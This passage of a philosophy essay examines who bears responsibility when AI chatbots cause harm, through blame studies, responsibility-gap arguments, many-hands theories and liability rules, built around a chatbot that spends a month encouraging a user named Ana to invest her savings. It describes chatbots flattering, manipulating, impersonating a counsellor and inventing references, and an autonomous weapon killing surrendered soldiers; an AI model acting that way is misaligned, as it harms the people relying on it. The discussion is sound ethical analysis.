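People still blame machines, and public officials sometimes talk as if they should. Florida's attorney general, for example, has said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, tested whether people hold even a very simple AI assistant responsible. The 746 participants, recruited online, each read one short story about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, where an approaching car had priority. The driver's car had an AI assistant, switched on or off, that gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The driver crashed in some stories and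 avoided a crash in others. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, from −100 to 100.

| Change when the AI assistant was on instead of off | Driver's responsibility | Assistant's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Down 28 points | Up 47 points |
| No crash | Down 43 points | Up 137 points |

After a crash, participants still rated the active assistant 68 points below the driver. They gave the assistant 86 points more credit when a crash was avoided than responsibility when one happened. The driver's ratings showed no such difference.

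In a follow-up with 194 other participants, Longin and colleagues repeated the crash story with a warning system that had no AI. Switching the system on now made no significant difference to participants' ratings of the driver or the device. Yet participants in both studies described the assistant as a tool. It also made no difference whether the AI assistant spoke or vibrated, which suggests that a voice alone doesn't attract blame. But the voice only gave driving instructions, so the results don't show how people would judge a chatbot that argued with someone for a month.

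Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, studied situations closer to Ana's. They interviewed 34 people about 11 scenarios, showed them a manipulative and a neutral chatbot reply for each, and asked who was responsible for the manipulation. The answers depended on the kind of manipulation. When a chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it produced a list of academic references, some of them apparently invented, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. Six people blamed the user when the chatbot flattered someone excessively, and one participant said that users "just blindly trust" it.

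The difference may arise because posing as a counsellor looks like a company's decision, while invented references look like the model's own mistake. Some participants said that the company's disclaimers put it in a "grey area". The sample was small and mostly young, and the participants were judging conversations they had only read. The counts show that people divide the blame in different ways, but not how common each opinion is among users in general.

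Neither study can settle who is responsible. Longin and colleagues' participants shifted responsibility to a device when the story said it contained AI, and held it more responsible when things went well. Neither the AI label nor good luck at the junction seems capable of making a device a moral agent. Participants may also have used "responsible" partly in the causal sense, although their ratings of blame followed the same pattern. Even a follower of Strawson would have to show that these reactions are fitting. We can learn from the studies how customers and perhaps jurors are likely to react, which might be useful to a company that wants to avoid blame.

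### Whether blaming the system protects its maker

The fall in the driver's ratings is worrying. If people hold a driver less responsible because the car has an AI assistant, they might also hold a developer less responsible because its chatbot seems to have a mind. The critique of List calls this "algorithmic responsibility evasion" and concludes that humans remain responsible for what current systems do. List shares the worry and writes that nobody should escape the consequences of harm because "the algorithm did it".

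List replies by returning to the comparison with companies. When we hold a company responsible for a disaster, we don't excuse the manager who knowingly ordered the unsafe procedure, the directors who authorised it or the people who designed the organisation badly. Each of them answers for their own part. Similarly, people can be responsible for what an AI system does because they operated it, authorised its use or designed it. Holding the system responsible too needn't reduce their responsibility, because responsibility isn't a fixed quantity.

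Some evidence suggests that people can think this way. In the survey behind *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants rated the supervisor of a fully autonomous system as less responsible than the supervisor of a supervised one, but they rated the other parties whom the law might hold liable as more responsible when the system was autonomous. Autonomy appears to have shifted some of the blame from the supervisor to other human parties.

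The reply works better in theory than in practice, though. A company has assets, so a fine costs its owners money and gives them a reason to behave better, whereas blaming a chatbot penalizes nobody. List recognizes this problem and proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to bear responsibility or their legal representatives assume it. Funds or insurance might be needed to compensate victims. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI asks too much, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability is plausible only where there is an independent reason to hold the group responsible.

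If that is right, the humans' responsibility matters most in practice, whatever we decide about the machine. Although their participants gave divided answers, Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that human organisations should be accountable. Someone could accept this and still believe that a chatbot can be to blame, but that belief should never be a reason to ask less of the company.

### What the view implies for Ana

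The printed guide in version 1 can't respond to anything, so it bears no responsibility. The chatbot in version 2 can respond, but it only answers what Ana asks. Floridi and Sanders could call a false answer bad conduct. To call the system blameworthy, we would need some reason to think it could tell that the answer might harm her and could have acted differently because of that.

Version 3 is the strongest case for the view. The chatbot has information about Ana's savings and fears that no one at the company has read, so it may come closer to meeting List's knowledge condition than any human there. It also gives reasons and responds to hers. It matters whether the chatbot would have changed its advice if she had given it a good reason to, such as accounts showing that the restaurant couldn't pay its rent. We could only guess at this for a human friend, but investigators with the same model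 and the saved conversation could test it by running the exchange again with the accounts added, and then again with Ana merely sounding less keen. If only the change in her mood altered the advice, the chatbot was following her wishes, and there is little basis for saying it weighed reasons.

Passing that test would show that the chatbot responds to reasons, but not that it understood what losing the money would mean for her, or that it could care. On the evidence so far, the chatbot meets at most part of the standard for responsibility, and under List's own conditions we probably could not blame it yet.

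In version 4 the system acts as well as advises, which brings it closer to the agents that Martela studied. A defender of the view has more reason to count the transfer as the system's own action, particularly if the system chose when to pay and how much. Ana would still be responsible for authorising the transfer. Her sister, who authorised nothing, could also blame the system, but she would have to recover her half of the savings from Ana or the company.

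## The view that nobody is fully responsible

If the chatbot can't bear blame, and nobody at the company knew what it was telling Ana, then some of the blame that her loss seems to call for may belong to no one. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps* defines it as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories allow us to assign and how much we strongly intuit that someone should bear, so there can be a gap even if Ana is partly responsible. People who believe in these gaps think that one could remain even if we knew every fact about the case.

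### Machines that go on learning

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). In his account of ordinary objects, you are responsible if you burn your house down while using a candle properly, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Through a device's instructions, which for a candle can go unwritten, the maker tells the user what the device will do and so passes control to the user. Matthias argues that this transfer of control fails with learning machines.

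1. We can justly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. With ordinary machines, the maker or the user has this control, because the machine follows rules that the maker fixed in advance.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, in response to surroundings that its maker cannot foresee.
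4. So neither the maker nor the user can predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
5. We will keep using such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
6. So there will be more and more harms for which we can't justly hold anyone responsible.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting, which costs her firm a lot of money. The lift isn't defective. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors to improve, and its makers must allow them.

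The third premise fits chatbots only partly, because most of them keep the same internal settings during a conversation, and the developer can test the same model before releasing it. But Matthias also points out that nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by reading its settings, even after training has finished. Engineers can only test it and watch what it does. That is still largely true of chatbots, and no test will cover everything that millions of users might type.

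The fourth premise is a bigger problem, because it is about particular situations. In a footnote, Matthias considers a maker who knows that 97% of its lifts run close to their best possible performance. He replies that a statistic can't guarantee that a given lift won't make a mistake, so it doesn't help us decide who is responsible. The statistic still helps us decide whether the company should have sold the lift. Johannes Himmelreich, as summarised by Oimann and Tollon, argues similarly that a commander who can't control whether an autonomous weapon does a certain harm can still control the risk of it. When Anthropic found sycophancy in a quarter of conversations about relationships, it knew what sort of adviser it was offering, even though it couldn't have predicted how its model would respond to a particular user.

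### Weapons and punishment

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines a pilotless aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot had done this, we would charge him with a war crime.

Sparrow considers three candidates for blame: the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine. If the programmers warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets, and it has since learned from experience, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer is a better candidate, since we hold officers responsible when artillery shells land in the wrong place. But armies buy such weapons for their ability to choose their own targets, and the more a weapon really chooses,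 the less fair it is to blame the officer. Sparrow thinks we could hold the machine responsible only if we could punish it, which would mean making it suffer in a way we would regret if it turned out to be innocent.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't fully control them, but they don't understand enough to deserve the blame. He concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because an army owes it to the people it kills that someone can answer for their deaths. Matthias, by contrast, thinks we can't do without learning machines and must change our moral practices and laws to deal with the gap in responsibility.

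John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), separates compensation from punishment. Compensation is the easier problem, because the law can make a company pay without proof of fault, or set up an insurance fund. Punishment is harder because people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves to suffer for it. Danaher cites experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's rules, even at a loss to themselves, and fitted the punishment to how blameworthy the offender was. But robots lack the moral capacities needed to deserve punishment, and their makers have usually done nothing bad enough. On his account, retribution requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, so ordinary carelessness doesn't justify it. He concludes that people will want to punish someone but find nobody who deserves it.

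Matthias thinks that control and foresight are missing, while Danaher thinks that the situation mainly lacks a person who deserves punishment. Sparrow thinks that both are missing. Danaher was describing a mismatch, not objecting to robots, and his later *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that we should sometimes welcome such gaps. The desire to punish is also probably weaker after a bad investment than after a death, so a retribution gap is less of a worry in Ana's case than for a family whose child had died.

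### When a person has the last word

These arguments are mainly about machines that act by themselves, but Ana made the investment herself in the first three versions of her story. Danaher accepts that there would be no gap if robots were little more than tools, because we could blame the people controlling them.

Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. An expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but Matthias rejects this solution because the program is meant for places that have no expert. A chatbot always has a user who could check its answers, but users often ask because they don't know the answer, so they may be in much the same position as people in a place with no expert.

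Sparrow says that a version of the problem remains when humans make the final decision. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer interprets the radar data and marks each aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot has seconds to decide whether to fire. If the computer has marked a friendly aircraft as an enemy, it seems unfair to hold the pilot wholly responsible, even though he pulled the trigger.

Ana relied on a machine too, but she had a month to think and could have asked an accountant, so the argument applies less strongly to her. She is responsible for deciding to invest, and any gap in responsibility concerns what the chatbot contributed to that decision. The size of the gap depends on whether she had a real opportunity to check what the chatbot told her and any reason to think she should.

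### Assurances that nobody owes you

Guido Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (2025), argues that chatbots create a distinct responsibility gap, which doesn't depend on anyone suffering serious harm. He begins with speech acts, things we do by saying something, such as stating a fact, making a promise or giving an order. These normally create commitments. Someone who tells you that the bank opens on Sundays owes you the truth and should have a good reason for saying so. If I promise to mow your lawn and don't, you can complain in a way your neighbours can't. A legitimate order obliges the other person to carry it out.

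Löhr then argues that we have no other words for what chatbots produce. We say that the chatbot told us when the film starts, promised to be more careful or agreed to find a recipe. These descriptions imply that somebody owes us something. But a chatbot doesn't seem capable of owing anything, and Löhr argues that in many cases its maker doesn't owe us anything either, so nobody holds the commitment that the descriptions imply.

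Suppose Tom wants to walk to a tidal island. He asks a chatbot whether he can safely cross at four o'clock, and it replies that he can and that it will remind him when to start back. The reminder never comes, and the tide cuts him off.

If a local fisherman had told Tom this, he would have owed Tom the truth, or at least a good reason for what he said, and he would have owed him the reminder too. Tom could demand an explanation and an apology, and the fisherman couldn't reply that he had never promised the coastguard anything. The chatbot will also apologise if Tom complains, but we have seen that such an apology is only rote. The people at the company have probably never heard of the island, so it is odd to say that they assured Tom of anything.

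Critics of Matthias can say that the executive stuck on the 34th floor was the victim of an accident, and that we shouldn't look for someone to blame. Löhr thinks this reply fails for speech. An accident can happen without anyone being responsible for it, but it is hard to see how a promise could exist without someone having made it.

### Does the chatbot speak for the company?

The obvious answer is that the company made the promise and the chatbot only delivered it. Green and Michel (2022) defend a view of this kind in *What Might Machines Mean?*, arguing that machines can perform speech acts as proxies for the people who created them. Similarly, when a spokeswoman announces that the city council approves the money for a new bus station, the council does the approving, even if she voted against it.

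Löhr accepts this for simple transactions. If you order chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and get socks, Amazon owes you the chocolate. But he imagines a future Alexa that spends its first year learning its owner's habits, as the manual warns. You tell it to turn on the oven at six, and you come home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong with the device, which hasn't finished learning. They can't tell you why it failed or make it learn what you want. Löhr concludes that you have no complaint against Amazon unless the mistakes go on for so long that the product counts as defective.

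So either chatbots don't really make statements or promises, in which case Löhr thinks we have no language for what they do, or we must widen our idea of responsibility to cover chatbots. He prefers to widen it.

His examples make the company's excuse sound better than it is, because cold food is only a nuisance and the owner agreed to a year of learning. Tom could have drowned, and he had agreed to nothing like that. A company that lets its product tell people they are safe, knowing that this will sometimes be false, has made a decision that Tom can resent. It also seems possible to authorise a speaker without knowing everything they will say, as a shop does with a new sales assistant. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view when it held Air Canada responsible for what its website's chatbot had told a passenger.

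But this reply doesn't remove the gap entirely. Green and Michel, following the philosopher Philip Nickel, say that we normally expect a proxy to represent the aims of whoever it speaks for. Amazon presumably wants to sell chocolate, but an AI company has no opinion about whether the causeway will be dry at four, and it may have told its users not to rely on the chatbot for this. So we can hold the company responsible for the product while doubting that it gave Tom its word. Green and Michel themselves doubt that their approach works for every kind of speech act.

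The other option, that chatbots don't make statements or promises at all, is less mysterious than Löhr suggests. Green and Michel describe something simpler than a speech act, which they call verbal signalling. A tyre-pressure gauge conveys information because someone designed it to, without asserting anything, and a machine that produces sentences can do the same. On this view, Tom's chatbot was like a faulty gauge. The comparison fits the false statement about the tide quite well, but not the promised reminder, which was supposed to give Tom something to rely on rather than information about the world.

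Another approach treats the whole system as the speaker. In *AI Romance and Misogyny*, Holdier and Weirich study apps that offer a customisable romantic partner who is always available and never rejects the user. They accept that the individual messages may not count as speech, but argue that the app's design communicates the unjust idea that a man is entitled to control his partner. They think treating these systems as speakers helps to close the responsibility gap. It probably does for messages built into a product, because the company chose the design, but it helps less with a single false sentence about the tide.

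### People who deny that there is a gap

Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects the assumption, usually shared by both sides, that technology has opened a gap we must either close or avoid. As Oimann and Tollon explain, he follows Strawson in treating responsibility as a set of flexible practices. We can respond to harm by blaming someone or demanding an explanation, for example, and if one response doesn't fit, another may. Perhaps nobody at the company deserves Tom's resentment, but someone there can still explain what went wrong.

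Like Tigard, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide responsibility into parts, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They distinguish four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The last concerns whether people recognise and act on their duties to prevent harm. This seems a useful correction to Tigard, because one response, such as giving an explanation to a man who has nearly drowned, doesn't always make up for the lack of another.

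Peter Königs questions what the problem is. According to Oimann and Tollon, he suggests that the difficulty is finding out how responsible each person is, not that nobody is responsible. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, reports his answer to Danaher, which is that the law can impose sanctions to prevent future harm without claiming that anyone deserves to suffer, and that this may satisfy the public's desire for justice. If the courts can compensate victims and discourage carelessness without finding a culprit, then believers in the gap need to show what else we lose. Sparrow's answer for war is that we fail to respect the dead, but it is harder to say what the equivalent would be for Ana's savings.

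Gogoshin accepts that machines leave gaps in responsibility but denies that these gaps are new or make things worse. Philosophers have doubted for centuries that anyone truly deserves blame, and there is evidence that blaming people does harm. Gogoshin would rather we focused on how moral decisions are made, and on the people and agendas behind the technology.

Oimann and Tollon try to explain why the two sides make so little progress by examining what seven writers took responsibility to be. Those who believed in the gap, such as Sparrow, started with capacities like control, and asked whether anyone had enough of them. Those who started with our practices of blaming and demanding answers, such as Tigard, all denied there was a gap, because practices can adapt. So Sparrow and Tigard are partly arguing about different things. Their disagreement about robots rests on the older one between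 Strawson and the philosophers who put capacities first.

This is a good account of that dispute, but the older disagreement can't explain everything. Himmelreich, like Sparrow, starts with control, but he still denies the gap. They disagree about what kind of control is enough. For chatbots, the answer depends partly on what developers can measure and change, which we can find out without settling what responsibility is.

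### Taking responsibility by saying so

If there is a responsibility gap, someone might try to close it by volunteering to take the blame. In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, Kiener (2022) begins with Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens's proposal that a senior commander accept blame and punishment in advance for anything the army's robots do. Kiener objects that blame is a response to fault. We can blame a commander who is at fault whatever she has agreed to, and her agreement can't make blame appropriate if she isn't at fault, just as announcing that you deserve hatred can't make you deserve it.

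However, he thinks a person can take on answerability. Besides the obligation to explain the harm, this may bring obligations to apologise to the victims, to check on them and to prevent the harm from happening again. A person can acquire these obligations by declaring that they accept them, even after the harm has happened, much as making a promise creates an obligation.

Kiener bases his argument on David Owens's theory of promising. Owens holds that we can bind ourselves by promises because people have an interest in having authority over what others owe them. Kiener argues that people who suffer harm have a similar interest in somebody owing them answers. Being owed answers matters to them because it marks what happened as more than a natural misfortune. Being able to insist on the answers or let the matter drop also matters, because it gives them an active part in what happens next.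 Others have an interest in being able to meet this need.

Kiener limits the power to answer for a harm to people involved in developing or using the system. If a stranger offered to answer for Tom's ordeal, Tom might reasonably feel insulted. Kiener thinks the power is worth most when the person was close to the harm and contributed a lot to it, but a user is often closer to the harm, while an engineer may have contributed more.

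The proposal seems right about what victims want, but it relies on someone volunteering. Kiener argues against Champagne and Tonkens that the gap may stay open if the commander is free to refuse. A company is just as free to refuse, and its lawyers may well advise it to. Kiener admits that the power to make oneself answerable may have limited effect. He has since argued that responsibility for harm caused by AI is abundant. If he is right, there may be less need for volunteers.

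Trystan Goetze goes further and argues that the people who design these systems are morally required to take responsibility for them, even if they aren't to blame for the harm, because makers are morally entangled with what they make. Bernard Williams gives a parallel example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame him, but we would think badly of him if he shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him. If Goetze is right, a company does something wrong by refusing to answer for its chatbot, whatever we think about the original harm. It is harder to say which of the hundreds of people who worked on the model has this duty.

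### When victims can't make sense of what happened

Even if we settled who was responsible, the victim might not understand what had happened to her. Sparrow thinks that the relatives of someone killed in war are entitled to know the reasons for the killing. When a chatbot has shaped a person's decision, there may have been no reasons of that kind.

If a friend had talked Ana into investing, she could try to find out whether he was hoping for a commission, believed in the restaurant or just liked encouraging people. The answer would affect how she thought about him and whether she trusted her own judgment again. But when the chatbot brought up her fear of being poor in old age, nobody was trying to do anything to her. Even if the company accepted all the blame and repaid all the money, its engineers might only be able to tell her that people had tended to prefer answers like that one in training.

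That would be worth knowing, and OpenAI gave users an explanation of this general sort in its account of its sycophantic update. But such an explanation wouldn't tell Ana whether she had been manipulated, unlucky or foolish, and she might well conclude that she had been foolish. Engineers could help her more by rerunning the saved conversation to see what had changed the chatbot's advice, and they could do this whether or not anyone was to blame.

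### How much of Ana's loss is a gap?

Some of what happened to Ana was bad luck. Her friend was honest, the plan wasn't absurd, and restaurants often fail. Nobody needs to be responsible for the bad luck, so it isn't a gap in responsibility.

The printed guide leaves no gap in responsibility either, because its author chose every word and can answer for what it says. If the question-and-answer chatbot told her something false, Matthias would say that nobody could have predicted that particular answer. But any gap is small, because she could have checked the answer and the company could have tested how often its model got such questions wrong.

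The month of argument and praise is the example that best supports this view. We may think that Ana is less responsible than if she had decided alone, but the chatbot can't be responsible for the rest, and nobody at the company chose to use her fear against her. If the chatbot also assured her that her savings would be safe, Löhr would add that nobody can stand behind that assurance. But the company chose to offer a system that remembers what users confide in it and keeps answering their doubts, and it could have found out how often such conversations go wrong. The responsibility gap then shrinks to whatever careful testing would have missed, and a company that did no testing can't use that gap as an excuse.

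Ana's case is more like the lift case when the system also moves the money. If it pays what she approved, the transfer raises no new question about responsibility. If it pays more, for reasons nobody can reconstruct, anyone who gave an unpredictable program access to the bank account had accepted an obvious risk, though those who believe in a responsibility gap will say that nobody controlled the payment.

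Ana's sister could get her half of the savings back even if nobody is to blame, for example from an insurance fund. She may also want to know why the money was lost. Ana can tell her why she trusted the chatbot, but her sister would have to ask the company why the chatbot kept encouraging Ana to invest.

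## The view that several parties are responsible, the developer most of all

Suppose Ana's sister asks the company why the chatbot kept encouraging Ana to invest. The engineer who built the chatbot's memory wanted to save users from repeating themselves. The people who rated sample answers liked the warmer ones, and a manager approved the release because the test results looked good. Ana herself went back every evening and talked about her fears. None of them did anything outrageous, but without their actions the loss might not have happened.

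Some people think several parties are responsible at once, the developer most of all. Those who believe in a responsibility gap would say instead that some of the blame belongs to nobody.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands. He argued that because so many officials contribute to a government's policies, it is hard to identify anyone who is morally responsible for the results. The Alan Turing Institute's *Collective and Distributed Responsibility* lists climate change and medical negligence as other examples.

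Accounts of moral responsibility usually describe people whose actions have clear and direct consequences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). Few people who work on software are in that position. Helen Nissenbaum brought Thompson's problem into the ethics of computing in the 1990s, using the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. She also criticised three habits that make the problem worse: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without accepting liability for it.

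Chatbots increase the number of parties involved in a decision. *Accountability for large language models in health care* describes a patient who follows a chatbot's advice about how urgently to seek treatment and is harmed by a late diagnosis. Each of the other parties has a plausible defence. The clinician didn't write the advice, the health authority had approved the chatbot for a less risky purpose, and the company that sold it disclaims clinical liability.

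Mihaela Constantinescu and Muel Kaptein argued in 2025 that language models worsen the problem of many hands in organisations, and that we should trace responsibility across many agents, levels and interactions. If an adviser at a bank passes on a chatbot's bad advice, for example, we would ask about the adviser, the manager who told staff to use the chatbot, the bank that bought it and the company that trained it. We would also ask what they had told one another. Tracing responsibility is harder when the people involved work for different organisations with no clear hierarchy, a difficulty that *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* raises about self-driving cars.

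Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap is one of two older problems. If only individuals can be responsible, it is the problem of many hands. Otherwise, it is the problem of whether a group can be responsible as a group. If he is right, learning machines have made a familiar problem worse, and we can try solutions already worked out for governments and companies.

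### Responsibility without fault

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, deals with harms that arise when people do things that are harmless in themselves. He thinks ethics has neglected these harms because it concentrates on intentions. If Alice means to cause one thing and Bob another, and together they cause a third, it doesn't follow that they meant to cause the third. So if people are responsible only for what they intend, nobody is responsible for it.

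Floridi therefore starts with whoever suffered the harm and works backwards:

1. Identify the harmful result.
2. Identify everyone whose actions helped to cause it.
3. Treat each of them, by default, as equally and fully responsible.
4. Get them to change what they do, so that the result improves.
5. Repeat this until the result is acceptable.

He took the idea from the way engineers train neural networks. When a network produces a wrong answer, a procedure called backpropagation works backwards through its connections and adjusts each one according to how much it contributed to the error. In a society, laws, codes of conduct, incentives and social pressure would do the adjusting, regardless of what anyone intended. Anyone who could show that they weren't involved would not be held responsible. Programs can belong to the network too if they meet Floridi's conditions for being agents, so the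 chatbot itself might be one of the responsible parties, which in practice would mean retraining it.

The third step resembles strict liability, the legal rule that can make the keeper of an animal or the maker of a defective product pay for damage even if no one proves they were careless. Floridi wants everyone to know the rule in advance, because people who expect to be held responsible together for a harm have a reason to monitor each other.

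Two Dutch cases show how the default can change. Traffic rules allowed two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court held all three cyclists in such a group fully responsible, including the two who had been riding legally until the third joined them, because any of them could easily have put things right. Another rule allowed three boats to moor side by side on the river Merwede. When a fourth joined them, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move.

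So although Floridi ignores intentions, it still matters who could easily have prevented the harm. Ana could have stopped typing, and the company could have changed how the chatbot responds to doubts, for her and every other user. Someone who rated a few hundred sample answers a year earlier is more like the owner of the first boat.

But if we ignore fault, we miss morally important differences between developers. Suppose one developer spends a year testing how its chatbot treats people who might lose their savings, another does no testing, and both chatbots do the same harm. Floridi's third step treats the two companies alike, although Ana's sister would have much more reason to resent the second. He can reply that his method is for preventing harm, not for blaming or punishing people, and that anyone who takes reckless risks is still individually responsible for them. He is then distributing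 something closer to a duty to put things right than to blame. We can reasonably ask people who did nothing wrong to accept that duty, but it doesn't tell us whether the company treated Ana badly.

Floridi also admits that his approach could make people too cautious. A company held fully responsible for every bad investment might stop its chatbot from discussing money, and people who can't afford a human adviser would have nobody to ask. He suggests rewarding people for taking reasonable risks, much as insurance lets businesses take them.

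### Too many responsible people

Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further than his earlier proposal about volunteers. He argues that harm caused by AI leaves us with an abundance of responsible people, so there is no gap to fill. His argument goes like this:

1. A person must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.
2. When AI does harm, many people have helped to cause it.
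3. Many of those people had a duty to guard against it.
4. So many people must answer for it.

The first premise is controversial because it doesn't require fault. Kiener defends it with Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect anything about his judgment. Kiener thinks the child's parents can demand an answer from him, even if he can only tell them that he did his best and failed.

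Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach and can't go today, that reason becomes a reason to go tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver had a duty to guard against hitting anyone. Now that he has hit a child, the next best thing includes facing the parents and answering their questions. Walking away would disrespect them and so harm them again. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, but doesn't claim to have proved it.

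He calls his idea strict moral answerability, borrowing "strict" from the law, following the philosopher Antony Duff. Under strict liability, a court can punish someone or make them pay even if they took every care. A person who is strictly answerable only owes an explanation, and can still escape blame by showing that they were careful.

For the second premise, Kiener imagines Carol, who designs software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear but occasionally mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, so Carol and Dan both contributed and both must answer for it. Carol would not have to answer for the crash if she had only designed a faulty backup system, and Dan's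 settings had caused the crash before that system would have.

The third premise is easy to accept for cars, since everyone involved with them has a duty to guard against hitting people. It also fits some conversations, such as one Kiener mentions in which Amazon's Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. Anyone who works on such a product surely has a duty to prevent that. But it is much less obvious that a developer has a duty to protect adults from risky investments, since a bookshop that sells investment guides has no such duty. People who disagree about Ana may be disagreeing about this premise, and Kiener's examples don't settle it.

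Abundance also creates a practical problem, because we can't make hundreds of people answer for every harm, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener thinks volunteers can help. Someone who comes forward permits others to hold her answerable, so they do her no injustice. This also improves his earlier proposal, which seemed to let people create responsibility out of nothing, because the volunteer is already answerable and only makes it fair to start with her.

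People who believe in the gap can object that Kiener has changed the subject. They were worried that too few people deserve blame, and fifty people can each owe a short explanation without any of them deserving it. Kiener replies that his opponents must explain why we would still need blame if we had a fair system for making people answer. Ana, who lost her savings, might rather know why than see someone suffer for it. But the parents of a child who died after talking to a chatbot might listen to fifty careful explanations and still feel that something was missing.

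Kiener still allows blame when the answers show that someone was at fault. It seems right to seek answers before assigning blame, because we often can't tell who was careless until people have explained what they did.

### Sharing blame and dividing money

If two lifeguards leave a beach to buy ice cream and a swimmer drowns, the swimmer's family can blame each of them as much as they would blame a lone lifeguard, but they can collect the cost of the funeral only once.

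The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, whom Kiener quotes, writes that responsibility is not something to cut up "like a pie". Each lifeguard can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, because one person's bad behavior doesn't excuse another's. Similarly, even if Ana was foolish to invest everything, the company is no less to blame for how its chatbot treated her.

Sara Bernstein disagrees in part. She argues that a person's responsibility should be proportionate to how much they contributed to the outcome, but this is hard to measure. Suppose two assassins shoot the same man. In one case either bullet alone would have killed him, and in the other it took both. Each assassin contributes more in the first case if causing something means transferring energy to it, but more in the second if it means making a difference to whether it happens, because in the first case the man would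 have died anyway. Since we can't agree on the case in which an assassin contributes more, we are unlikely to find the exact percentage of Ana's decision that came from the chatbot.

Courts still have to divide the loss among the responsible parties. Suppose a user follows a chatbot's advice and loses $1 million, and a court finds the developer 50% at fault, the deployer 20% and the user 30%. If the law reduces her claim by her share of the fault but doesn't bar it, she can recover at most $700,000.

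If each company pays only its own share, she collects $500,000 from the developer and $200,000 from the deployer. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $700,000 from either company. If she collects it from the developer, the developer has to recover $200,000 from the deployer. As long as both companies can pay, everyone ends up in the same position under either rule.

The choice of rule matters if the deployer is bankrupt and cannot pay its $200,000 share. Either the user bears that loss or the developer covers it. A compromise would split it in proportion to their fault, 30 to 50, so the user would lose another $75,000 and the developer would pay another $125,000.

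| | User recovers | User's final loss | Developer's final cost | Deployer's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay, under either rule | $700,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Deployer bankrupt, each pays its own share | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Deployer bankrupt, developer pays for both | $700,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 | $0 |
| Deployer bankrupt, missing share divided | $625,000 | $375,000 | $625,000 | $0 |

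The developer doesn't become more blameworthy when the deployer runs out of money. The developer can fairly complain about paying for someone else's mistake, but so can the user. The best argument for making the developer pay is that it chose to do business with the deployer and could have checked whether the deployer had insurance.

Other consequences can also fall on different parties. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* suggests that the company that designed a weapon might compensate the victims, while the commander who used it suffers a setback in their career. With a chatbot, the company might pay the damages while the executive who ignored the test results loses her job.

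### Why the developer might bear the most

Coeckelbergh (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, points out that calling responsibility "distributed" doesn't tell us how to distribute it. He discusses Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and had to shut down after it began producing racist and misogynistic comments. According to one analysis, the designers, the developers and those who decided to put Tay on Twitter were mainly to blame. Coeckelbergh isn't sure why the users who interacted with it should be much less responsible.

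Voinea and colleagues start from a modest moral duty, related to the one in negligence law, to take reasonable steps to avoid contributing to harm that a sensible person could foresee. This duty depends on what someone can foresee and prevent, so they deny that a developer is less responsible than a novelist just because it doesn't control what its chatbot will tell a particular user. The developer can look for patterns across its users' conversations and change the chatbot when it finds something dangerous, while Ana has only her own conversation to go on.

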